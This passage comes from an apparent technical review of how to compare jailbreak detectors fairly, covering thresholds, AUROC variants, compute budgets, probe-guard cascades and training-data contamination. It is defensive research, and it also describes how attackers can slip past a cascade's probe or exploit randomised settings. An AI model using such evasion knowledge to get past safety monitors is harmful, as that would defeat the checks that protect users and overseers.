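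These probabilities are often very close to 0 or 1, and rounding them can create ties. If 3% of benign prompts share the top score of 1.000, no threshold can flag just 1% of benign prompts. Using log-probabilities at full precision usually breaks the ties.

Some providers return only the guard's label. The tester can then measure the guard's false-positive rate and adjust the probe's threshold to match it. Fomin did this with the judge model, which flagged 4.4% of benign prompts. At that rate, the judge caught more plain harmful requests than the probe (85.8% vs. 67.0%), slightly fewer jailbreaks (60.0% vs. 62.7%) and far fewer indirect injections (7.1% vs. 64.9%).

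The drawback is that the guard's makers have in effect chosen the false-positive rate for the comparison. To get a result at a lower rate, a tester can ignore a random share of the guard's flags. For example, ignoring a random two thirds of LlamaGuard's flags in Fomin's test would lower its false-positive rate from 3.0% to 1.0% and its detection of jailbreaks from 28.9% to about 9.6%. No one would run a guard this way, but it shows that LlamaGuard can detect at least that share of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate. A tester with access to its scores could probably get it to detect more.

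Leaving a guard at the threshold its makers chose can make it seem almost useless on a task for which they didn't design it. Sadhu and colleagues compared their compliance readout with several guards, first at the original thresholds and then at thresholds chosen with labelled examples from the compliance task. These are the F1 scores:

| Detector | Original threshold | Threshold from ten pairs | Threshold from all calibration data |
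|---|---|---|---|
| Activation readout | 0.897 | 0.871 | 0.895 |
| General-purpose model as judge | 0.831 | 0.748 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |

At its original threshold, Qwen3Guard caught only about 8% of violations and flagged about 0.2% of compliant cases, even though it ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908. Changing the threshold raised its F1 from 0.158 to 0.804 without any retraining. The paper's main table lists 0.804 as the result for ten pairs, but its more detailed appendix gives 0.766 for ten pairs and 0.804 for all the data.

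The readout's score barely moved because Sadhu and colleagues had already set its original threshold on the compliance task. The first column compares a detector whose threshold was set for the task with several whose thresholds were not. The third column removes that advantage, and the readout's lead over Qwen3Guard shrinks from 0.739 to 0.091. At a 10% false-positive rate, the readout still caught 87.1% of violations, compared with 69.7% for Qwen3Guard. But the readout was also trained on examples of the task, and changing the threshold doesn't remove that difference.

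Recalibrating with too few examples can also make a detector worse. In the middle column, using ten pairs lowered the judge's F1 from 0.831 to 0.748, which suggests that its original threshold was already close to a good one.

The guards' makers trained them to detect harmful content, not breaches of regulations, so their original thresholds may suit jailbreak detection much better.

### AUROC, one rate or a range of rates

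Even with the thresholds set properly, the choice of measure can determine which detector ranks first. These results are for three of Tehabsim and colleagues' detectors on Llama-3, averaged over the twelve attack families. The perplexity detector measures how surprising the wording is and reads only the text.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 5% target | Detection at 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
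| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |

MTK beats the linear probe on AUROC and at the 5% false-positive target, but at the 1% target the probe catches more than twice as many attacks as MTK. Their realised false-positive rates were nearly the same, so a difference in strictness explains little of this. The perplexity detector's AUROC is not far above chance, yet it almost matches MTK at the 1% target. It catches every SAA attack, because optimised suffixes look like gibberish, but does much worse on attacks written in fluent language.

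AUROC can mislead in this way because it averages detection over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. Nine tenths of that range is above 10%, where few operators would run a detector. Measuring detection at a single low false-positive rate avoids this problem, but the result can depend on a handful of benign prompts.

Cunningham and colleagues used a compromise, *log-space AUROC*, which averages detection over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. If D(f) is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of f, then

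log-space AUROC = (1 / ln(b/a)) ∫ D(f)/f df, from a = 0.001 to b = 0.1

where dividing by ln(b/a) gives a perfect detector a score of 1. Rates between 0.1% and 1% contribute half of the result, and rates between 1% and 10% contribute the other half. In ordinary AUROC, the same two ranges contribute 0.9% and 9%.

Suppose a probe catches 60% of attacks at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 1%, 70% between 1% and 10%, and 85% at higher rates. A guard catches 20%, 80% and 99% in the same ranges. Ignoring rates below 0.1%, the ordinary AUROC is about 0.83 for the probe and 0.96 for the guard. The log-space AUROC, computed from 0.1% to 10%, is 0.65 for the probe and 0.50 for the guard. An operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of 5% should still choose the guard, because it catches 80% of attacks at that rate and the probe catches 70%.

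Log-space AUROC is useful for comparing detector designs before anyone has chosen a false-positive rate. It requires many benign prompts, because a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags only about one in a thousand of them. If an operator already knows what false-positive rate is acceptable, the detection rate at that level is more useful, preferably reported with its uncertainty and separately for each attack family.

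None of the three measures shows whether a threshold will keep the same false-positive rate on new traffic. Testers normally calculate them from the test's own benign prompts, which amounts to assuming a perfectly calibrated threshold. The linear probe would have had the same AUROC on ToxicChat whether its threshold was calibrated on Dolly or on ToxicChat, but it flagged about three to six times as many benign prompts with the Dolly threshold.

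### Everyday prompts and hard ones

Two detectors with the same false-positive rate on one set of benign prompts may have very different rates on another. Sadhu and colleagues measured how often detectors flagged ordinary instructions from Alpaca and Dolly, and how often they flagged harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from XSTest and the hard subset of OR-Bench.

| Detector | Alpaca and Dolly | XSTest, safe prompts | OR-Bench, hard prompts |
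|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.3% | 1.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.1% | 5.6% | 56.8% |
| Activation readout | 18.2% | 43.7% | 32.7% |

On everyday instructions, WildGuard is far better than the readout, but on OR-Bench it flags more than twice as many prompts. XSTest doesn't agree with OR-Bench, even though both are meant to be difficult, so a single set of hard prompts can't represent them all. (The readout's high rates partly reflect a threshold that Sadhu and colleagues chose for compliance cases.)

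The right mixture depends on the traffic. If a share h of benign prompts resembles the hard OR-Bench prompts and the rest resembles Alpaca and Dolly, then

overall false-positive rate = (1 − h) × everyday rate + h × hard rate

If hard prompts made up 1% of benign traffic, WildGuard would flag about 1.0% of that traffic and the readout about 18.3%. The readout would raise fewer false alarms only if hard prompts made up more than about 30%. That might be true of a service for security researchers or crime novelists, but it is very unlikely for a general chatbot.

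False-positive rates can differ even between ordinary sources of benign prompts. In Fomin's test, the probe flagged 17.4% of office emails but only 0.4% of Dolly prompts at the same threshold of 0.5. The emails made up about a quarter of the benign prompts but, going by the published rates, more than 60% of the false positives. Without them, the probe's overall false-positive rate would have been about 3.4% instead of the reported 6.8%. An operator whose chatbot never receives emails could therefore use a lower threshold than the one in Fomin's matched comparison, and would catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

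Hard prompts can also change how text-based detectors rank against each other. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, neural text classifiers did best on familiar data and on the main set of unfamiliar data, but a simple word-based classifier was unexpectedly competitive on a benchmark of harmless prompts designed to resemble injections.

If a tester sets thresholds on hard prompts alone, both detectors will be stricter than they need to be in everyday use, and the one that handles such prompts worse will lose more of its detections. Cunningham and colleagues included OR-Bench in their harmless test data and warn that false-positive rates on it are likely to be much higher than on typical traffic. The fairest choice for an operator is to set both thresholds on a sample of everyday traffic, which contains hard prompts in their natural proportion. The tester can then run the hard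 prompts separately at the same thresholds and report those results too. Suppose a probe and a guard tie on the main test, each flagging 1% of everyday prompts and catching 65% of attacks, but the probe flags 35% of harmless questions about drugs and weapons and the guard flags 15%. The guard is then the better choice for a pharmacy's chatbot.

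## Comparing detectors at equal compute

Two detectors can flag the same share of benign prompts while one needs a million times as much computation as the other. An operator with millions of users will care about that difference, so a fair comparison has to report the resources each detector uses. Detectors matched on one resource may still differ greatly on another.

### What there is to match

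A language model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A guard with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, and a protected model with 70 billion needs about 140 billion, so the guard adds about 11% to the compute used by the protected model. A linear probe on an activation vector of 8,192 numbers needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 16,000 operations per token. This is about a millionth of what the guard adds.

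| What to match | Guard with 8 billion parameters | Linear probe on a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute per token | 16 billion operations | 16,000 operations |
| Memory for the weights, at two bytes each | 16 gigabytes | 16 kilobytes |
| Added delay | Up to one forward pass of the guard | Almost none |
| Training compute per token | 48 billion operations in each epoch | About 54 billion operations, once |
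| Size of the model whose representations it uses | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |

The 11% assumes that both models process the same number of tokens, which they often don't. If T is the number of tokens that each model processes, then

added compute = (N_guard × T_guard) / (N_protected × T_protected)

Suppose a user sends 200 tokens and the protected model replies with 800. A guard that reads only the prompt adds 2.3%. If its template contains 300 tokens of instructions, it adds 5.7%, and if it also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, it adds about 17%. (The formula leaves out the part of the cost that grows with the length of the context, so it works less well for very long prompts.)

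A detector that uses more compute doesn't always add more delay. In a 2025 Anthropic study of low-compute detectors, Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small guard can run in parallel with the protected model, so it need not delay the first word of the reply. One of their probes does add a delay, because it makes the protected model read an extra question after the prompt. When the detector also screens the reply, a probe has its score as soon as the model produces each token, while a separate guard is at least one forward pass behind.

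Either detector can take more compute to train. Fine-tuning a guard model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token, because working out the weight updates takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training a probe first requires running the large model up to the chosen layer. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80 in a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes about 54 billion operations per token, slightly more than one epoch of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter guard. A tester who stores the activations can then train many more probes with very little extra compute. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs 100 times from different random starting points. But when they added prompts of up to a million tokens to the training data, the activations no longer fitted in their chips' memory, and training took 22 times as much compute.

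For most operators, added compute matters more than training compute, because they pay it on every prompt.

### What a probe borrows from a large model

The protected model does up to 140 billion operations on each token before the probe does its own 16,000. If the probe beats a small guard model, that may be because it benefits from the protected model's computation rather than because it has access to activations.

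*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on three sizes of Qwen3 to detect requests for help with chemical weapons. The scores are log-space AUROCs, which measure detection at low false-positive rates.

| Probe design | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights each token by its own score | 0.636 | 0.667 | 0.706 |
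| Averages over windows of 16 tokens, then weights the windows | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.770 |
| Averages the eight highest-scoring windows | 0.762 | 0.790 | 0.805 |

Every probe design improved, by 0.036 to 0.070, on a model four times the size. These gains probably come mostly from the larger model, although the probes also had more weights because they read every layer. Probe design mattered even more, since the best design on the smallest model beat the simplest one on the largest.

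In another experiment, they encoded prompts with five simple ciphers that Llama-3.1-8B could not read, and their probes' AUROCs were between 0.57 and 0.67. After they fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, the AUROCs rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. The probes were not retrained, and they added the same amount of compute both times. A guard also depends on what its own model can read, so a test with ciphers or rare languages may mainly show which of the two models can read them.

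Three controls help to separate the size of the model from access to its activations.

The most direct is a guard fine-tuned from the same model that the probe reads. He and colleagues made one from Llama-3.1-8B using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them. These are the log-space AUROCs:

| Domain | Probe | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.822 | 0.824 |
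| Chemical weapons | 0.763 | 0.664 |
| High-stakes conversations in general | 0.665 | 0.740 |

With model size held equal, the probe tied once, won once and lost once. The win is hard to interpret. The paper's results for individual datasets average 0.817 for the probe on chemical weapons, not 0.763, which would make its lead larger. But He and colleagues chose which activations to read by comparing their performance, and the comparisons they report use the test sets. On this model and domain, the activations they chose scored 0.12 higher than the ones most probes read, so much of the lead may come from that choice.

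In the same comparison, the gap between the classifier and the probe depends on whether the budget is memory or compute. He and colleagues report that the classifier adds 344 times as many parameters as the probe (about 90 million against 262,000). But the LoRA additions alter the activations in every layer, so the model has to process the whole text a second time. By the 2N rule, the classifier needs about 16 billion operations per token and the probe roughly 500,000, a ratio of about 30,000. A guard that shares the protected model's weights therefore adds little memory but uses as much compute as the protected model itself.

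A second control is to train a probe on the guard's own activations. Suppose a probe catches 76% of attacks when it reads a 70-billion-parameter protected model and 61% when it reads an 8-billion-parameter guard, with the same training prompts and tuning. Both probes read activations, so access to activations can't explain the 15-point difference. If the guard's ordinary output catches 70%, the guard uses its own representations better than a linear probe does. The guard's developers may have trained it on similar attacks, though, which would affect its activations. Training a probe on the guard's base model, before safety training, avoids that problem.

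The remaining control is to copy the protected model's last layer and retrain only the copy. This classifier shares all the earlier layers with the protected model, so it uses the same representations as a late-layer probe but can combine them in more complicated ways. If it does much better than the probe, the activations held information that the probe did not use. Anthropic's 2025 study includes this control.

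### Anthropic's comparison

Cunningham and colleagues trained detectors to identify prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They used the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts for every detector, half of them harmful. Claude models had written the prompts and then disguised them with jailbreak templates, ciphers and other languages. Each language-model classifier trained on one pass through the data. Five of these classifiers were complete models from one family. The largest was the protected model itself, fine-tuned as a classifier, and the other four would add about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% to the protected model's compute.

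Three linear probes read the protected model's activations. The first averaged the activations over the whole prompt. The second scored every token and took the maximum of a moving average of the scores. The third read the activations at the last token of an added question about whether the prompt contained harmful biological information.

The test included about 4,000 prompts made from dangerous questions, some disguised in ways that did not appear in the training data. Another 2,500 came from people who had tried to jailbreak an earlier system. The table gives each detector's log-space AUROC.

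| Detector | Added compute | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% (illustrative) | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe on an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About level with the 25% classifier |
| Whole protected model, fine-tuned | 100% | Slightly above one retrained layer |

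The study's summary rates the probes slightly lower, as comparable to the 2% classifier. Even so, the moving-average probe has a clear advantage at equal compute, since it matches or beats a classifier that uses 20 times as much compute. The probe on an added question has no such advantage, because a standalone classifier that added 3% would presumably also perform between the 2% and 9% ones.

Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential, so the compute figures marked as illustrative are rough stand-ins for the real ones. The main results don't depend on them very much. The moving-average probe would have to use 20 times its stated compute to use as much as the 2% classifier, and the retrained layer would have to use about six times its stated compute to reach 25%.

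The retrained layer also helps explain why the probes fell short of full fine-tuning. It did far better than the third probe, although both used the same underlying model and the same added question. The activations evidently contained much more usable information than a linear probe extracted. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain.

The size of the underlying model also mattered. On validation prompts, which resembled the training data, the partly retrained models had a much higher loss (a measure of error) than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test. Their loss was similar to that of much smaller classifiers, which did far worse on the test. Choosing detectors by validation loss would have ruled out some of the best ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger model helps the detector generalise to unfamiliar prompts.

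The standalone classifiers might have performed better with more training. Each of the smaller models was trained on an amount of data proportional to its size, but a company that planned to run one on every prompt could train it for much longer, or train it to imitate a larger classifier. This would require more training compute but leave the added compute per prompt unchanged, and it could easily close some of the gap to the probes.

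The people who wrote the 2,500 jailbreaks were attacking other models, not these detectors, and had no access to the probes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model that the attacker is manipulating. The study also covers only biological weapons, so its results may not hold for jailbreaks in general.

### Newer probes against larger guards

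In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and found that reading fewer layers gave worse results. Reading every layer adds little compute. For a model with 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, a probe on all layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token, while even a guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

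One study compared a probe with a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and a guard about a third of that size, with all three set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It did better than the smaller guard and almost as well as the larger one. But it flagged harmless scientific questions more often, so an operator whose users are mostly chemists might still prefer a guard.

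This is a stronger result for probes than the one from 2025, but the two studies differ in the models, the attacks and the training method, and the newer detectors read the model's replies as well as the prompts. The probe also has the advantage of reading the activations of a model that is probably much larger than either guard. Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier from Sonnet 4 and used it to label the probe's training data. Running that classifier on the same 7,000 exchanges would show how much better or worse the probe does than a guard built on the same model.

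Kramár and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and one of their baselines is the same model prompted to classify the request. The error rates below combine nine test sets and give most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts.

| Detector | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% |
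| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% |
| Best probe trained on long prompts | 2.38% |
| Best probe trained without long prompts | 2.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 3.71% |
| Linear probe on the average activation | 6.18% |

In Kramár and colleagues' full results, the language models Flash and Pro both have lower error rates than every probe, although they write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models. The margins are small and the error bars wide, so the order of the top four is uncertain. The difference in cost is much clearer, as the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The probes' error rates ranged from 2.4% to 38.1%, though they cost almost the same to run.

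The comparison controls for the model but not for training. The probes learned from about 3,200 labelled examples, while the language models only received instructions. A fine-tuned Flash might have done considerably better than the prompted one.

### Running the guard on some of the prompts

An operator doesn't have to choose between a cheap probe and an expensive guard. In a cascade, the probe scores every prompt and passes only the suspicious ones to the guard. The average cost per prompt is

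cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the probe, c₂ is the cost of the guard and f is the share of prompts that the probe passes on. Because attacks are rare, f is nearly the same as the share of benign prompts passed on. This share can be much higher than the false-positive rate an operator would accept for refusals, since a benign prompt that reaches the guard costs some compute but usually still gets an answer.

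In the first section's example, the company's guard caught about 72 of 1,000 attacks by reading a random tenth of the prompts, and the probe alone caught 610. Suppose the company instead uses the probe to select the tenth that the guard reads, and those prompts include 900 of the attacks. If the guard flags 680 of them, the combination catches more attacks than the probe alone and uses the same compute as the random check.

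The formula explains one result in Anthropic's 2025 study. Cunningham and colleagues tested various detectors as the first stage, with the fully fine-tuned protected model as the second, which uses 100% of the protected model's compute. The moving-average probe was the best first stage for total budgets below 5%, although the retrained layer is the better detector. With a budget of 5%, the probe can pass on (5 − 0.1)/100 = 4.9% of benign prompts, but the retrained layer can pass on only (5 − 4.25)/100 = 0.75%. With larger budgets, the retrained layer generally did better. With either first stage, the two-stage detector used less than a tenth of the full classifier's compute without much loss of performance.

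The same arithmetic reproduces the compute savings in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In one cascade, the first stage used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Replacing the first stage with a probe that passed on 5.5% of traffic lowered the total to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction.

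| System | Compute, relative to the previous system | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system, separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

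The percentages in the compute column are relative to the previous safeguards' compute, not the protected model's. The final system needs 3.5% of the compute those safeguards used. An early version of them added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If the previous system in the table added about the same, the final one adds less than 1%. The final system also uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier in the second row, but not all of that reduction is due to the probe. Newer models and a more efficient pipeline had already cut the second-stage classifier's compute to a third.

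Unlike in the 2025 study, people attacked these systems directly, spending an estimated 1,736 hours on the final one. The vulnerability counts are too small to show that the probe made the system safer. At the rate found for the cascade of two classifiers, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a nearly even chance of finding no more than one. But the results suggest that the eightfold reduction in compute didn't make the system much weaker.

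A cascade can outperform its own guard. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku-based guard's scores than the smaller guard's scores did. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku-based guard's caught more attacks than averaging the two guards' scores, and used less compute. On their collection of attacks, a cascade that combined the probe's scores with the Haiku-based guard's was more robust than that guard alone and used a hundredth of the compute. In real traffic, where the final system sent 5.5% of exchanges to the guard, it would use about 18 times less compute than running the guard on every exchange.

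McKenzie and colleagues also averaged probe and guard scores, in a cascade that detects high-stakes conversations. The cascade ran the guard only on the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, and averaged the two scores for those. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter guard running on 40% of conversations, it matched the AUROC of running that guard on all of them. Combining the probe with a 1-billion-parameter guard gave better results than either alone, even though the guard was worse than the probe. Adding the probe didn't make the best guard, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, more accurate, but the cascade came close to that guard's performance with much less compute.

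Selecting the conversations with probe scores closest to the median works because half of the test set was high-stakes, which puts the median near the boundary between the two classes. In traffic where 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the median prompt is ordinary, and the guard would mostly check harmless requests, such as those about recipes and homework. An operator should instead send the guard prompts that the probe scores above a threshold, or between two thresholds if the probe may also refuse the most obvious attacks by itself.

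Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Their best cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone with about a fiftieth of the compute, though again with wide error bars. They give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If every prompt took the same compute, those shares would mean about a twelfth or a thirty-third of the compute, not a fiftieth. Part of the difference may be that some of their test prompts are nearly a million tokens long and take far more compute to check than a short question. When lengths vary this much, f should be the share of tokens passed on, not the share of prompts.

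### Why a curve is fairer than two scores

A tester who compares one probe with one guard can often decide which wins by choosing the guard's size. In Anthropic's 2025 study, the moving-average probe beats the 2% classifier and loses to the 9% one. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons would be accurate, but an operator with a 5% compute budget could not use it to choose a detector.

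Testers can plot performance against added compute for every available option, including guards of several sizes and cascades that pass on different shares of prompts. An option can be ruled out if another performs better with less compute. The operator then chooses the best remaining option within the compute budget. Each point needs its own thresholds, chosen so that the whole system, not just its first stage, has the intended false-positive rate. If a compute estimate is uncertain, as Anthropic's illustrative ones are, the tester can draw it as a range.

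A straight line can join neighbouring points on the curve, because an operator could use one setting for a random share of prompts and the other for the rest. Kramár and colleagues work out the best curve of this kind for a cascade with two thresholds. They also advise against choosing settings at random in a real defence, since an attacker could resend the same prompt until it met the weaker setting.

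Curves also show when extra compute stops helping. In the Gemini tests, the error fell as the cascade sent more prompts to the language model, reached a minimum and then rose again. Kramár and colleagues drew these curves from the test data, so the minimum error is probably slightly lower than it would be on new prompts.

The curve also depends on which attacks are used to draw it, particularly for cascades in which the probe can clear prompts without sending them to the guard. An attacker who finds a wording that the probe scores as harmless bypasses the guard entirely. Suppose 90% of ordinary jailbreaks reach the guard, but only 30% of those written to fool the probe do. If the guard flags 80% of the jailbreaks it receives, the cascade would catch 72% of the ordinary jailbreaks and 24% of those written to fool the probe, using almost the same compute. The tester should therefore draw a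 second curve using attacks written to fool the probe.

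## Public jailbreak prompts in training data

Most comparisons take their attacks from public collections, which anyone can train on. If a detector was trained on a test prompt, it may catch that prompt only because it memorised it. Such leaks are usually accidental, and they can raise the scores of both probes and guard models.

### How test prompts leak

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, report a leak in their own work. They trained a small classifier to detect harmful Polish text, using 26,248 examples from public datasets and synthetic prompts. The training data contained 899 of the 900 rows in PL-Guard, a benchmark that had looked ideal for testing the classifier because people had labelled it by hand and it included 200 safe texts. The careful labels had also made PL-Guard attractive for training, and they had included its test set as an ordinary source.

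On PL-Guard, the classifier had an F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text and flagged 1.0% of safe texts. Górski and colleagues attributed these scores to memorisation and excluded the benchmark from their results. On a benchmark with no matching rows, the classifier had an F1 of 0.562 and flagged 35.7% of safe texts. That benchmark is machine-translated and has noisier labels, so memorisation probably explains only part of the difference.

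Public datasets also draw on one another. A Polish cyberbullying benchmark shared 149 of its 1,000 rows with the same training data because both drew on an older collection. Developers of guard models use these sources too. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) trained one version of their jailbreak detector on TrustAIRLab's collection of in-the-wild jailbreaks, which other researchers use to test guards.

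A probe can benefit from leaked test prompts even if its own training data are clean, because the protected model's refusal training may well include public jailbreaks. Suppose the model has learned to refuse a particular role-play prompt. Its activations on that prompt probably contain a strong sign of refusal, which a probe can detect if it has learned from other prompts what refusal looks like. On a new jailbreak that the model doesn't recognise, the sign may be missing, in which case the probe's detection rate on public prompts would overstate how well it detects new ones.

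If the developer has released the model as it was before safety training, a tester can train the same probe on both versions. A larger gap in the probe's performance between public and new prompts after safety training would suggest this kind of leak, but wouldn't prove it, because safety training also changes how the model represents harmful requests in general.

### Searching the training data

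An audit compares every test prompt with every training text. The simplest kind looks for exact matches after normalising the text to remove differences that don't matter. Górski and colleagues normalised all text by converting it to lower case and collapsing repeated spaces.

A single changed word defeats this method, so a second kind of audit compares n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words. If G(x) is the set of n-grams in test prompt x and G(T) is the set in all the training texts, then

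overlap = (number of n-grams in both G(x) and G(T)) / (number of n-grams in G(x))

and the tester inspects or removes prompts above some chosen overlap.

A third kind uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. For each test prompt, the tester finds the training text with the highest cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

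where u and v are the two vectors and |u| and |v| are their lengths. Someone then reads the closest pairs and decides which are copies.

Suppose the training data contain "Write a phishing email to a bank customer". This is what each audit would find for four test prompts, using sequences of three words:

| Test prompt | Exact match | N-gram overlap | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence in capitals | Yes | 100% | Probably very high |
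| The same sentence with "for" in place of "to" | No | 50% | Probably very high |
| "Draft a message that tricks people into revealing their bank password" | No | 0% | Probably high |
| The same sentence in Polish | No | 0% | High if the embedding model handles both languages |

A model can learn the answers to a test from paraphrases of its questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on tests after training on rephrased versions of their questions. N-gram filters did not catch the rephrased questions.

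Jailbreaks cause a further problem for n-gram audits, because the wrapping is often much longer than the request. For example, a 300-word role-play followed by a 10-word request contains 306 five-word sequences. If the role-play is in the training data and the request is new, the overlap is at least 296/306, or 97%. If the request is in the training data and the role-play is new, the overlap can be as low as 6/306, or 2%. A tester who removes every prompt with more than 50% overlap would discard the first prompt and keep the second. Auditing the wrapping and the request separately is better.

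Attackers also disguise text with look-alike letters from other alphabets, extra spaces, or digits in place of letters. These changes can hide a copy from the first two audits. Górski and colleagues wrote a program that reverses many such changes before their classifier reads a prompt. Running a similar program before the audit would reveal more copies.

Choosing a similarity cutoff for embeddings is difficult. In Fomin's benchmark, the average text similarity was 0.635 within a dataset and 0.545 between datasets, so even unrelated prompts can seem fairly similar. A low cutoff would remove different requests on the same topic, and a high one would miss loose paraphrases.

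Fomin's audit found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets. All of these were benign, such as common instructions and email headers, so no attack appeared verbatim in two datasets. Public attack sets therefore don't always copy from one another, although this count misses paraphrases and the same request in a different wrapping. Fomin writes that leave-one-dataset-out evaluation eliminates the leak, but if a held-out prompt has a copy in another dataset, that copy stays in the training data. These benign copies may have made the probe's false-positive rate look slightly lower than it was.

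All three audits require the training data, which makers of guard models often don't publish. Górski and colleagues could check their own training data but not that of the rival guards in their comparison. Angulo and colleagues recommend recording a detector's status as "unknown" when its training data is unavailable, because finding no evidence of a leak doesn't show that there was none.

If an audit covers only the probe's training data, the guard keeps any advantage it has from leaked prompts, as it does with a strict split. Writing new prompts and keeping them private avoids much of this problem if they are new in substance. Angulo and colleagues point out that a private test set can still leak through the public material its authors used. A prompt that puts a request from a public list into a new role-play is only partly new.

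### When scores fall on new prompts

If nobody can inspect a guard model's training data, a large drop in accuracy on new prompts can suggest that the model was trained on the public ones, but can't prove it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that training on the public prompts may explain the large drops, but acknowledges that the results don't establish this.

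Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. The public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 benign ones, while the new set has 135 harmful and only 10 benign. A detector that never flagged anything would need no training data, but its accuracy would still fall by nearly 32 points, from 38.5% on the public set to 6.9% on the new one.

(The rows of Young's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445. The benign rows add up to 610, and the table gives their total as 510. Young's error analysis also uses 510, and the published accuracies fit that number, so the total of 1,445 is probably right and one of the benign rows is too high.)

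Detection rates on harmful prompts alone don't depend on the mix of harmful and benign prompts. Young doesn't report these rates separately for the two sets, but the published accuracies give a range for each. The ranges below allow for each guard classifying anywhere from zero to all ten of the new benign prompts correctly.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
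|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard's accuracy fell by 26 points, almost entirely because the two sets contain different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. It caught about the same share of the harmful prompts in both. Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell by at least 53 points, so the different proportions alone do not explain its drop in accuracy.

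Granite Guardian's small drop is weak evidence of how well it generalises, because a guard that often fails on both sets can also have a small drop between them. It classified only 65.7% of benign prompts correctly, and in 11.1% of its responses it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Young gives two figures for the share of harmful prompts it missed, 12.5% and 51%. The larger one probably includes responses with no readable verdict.

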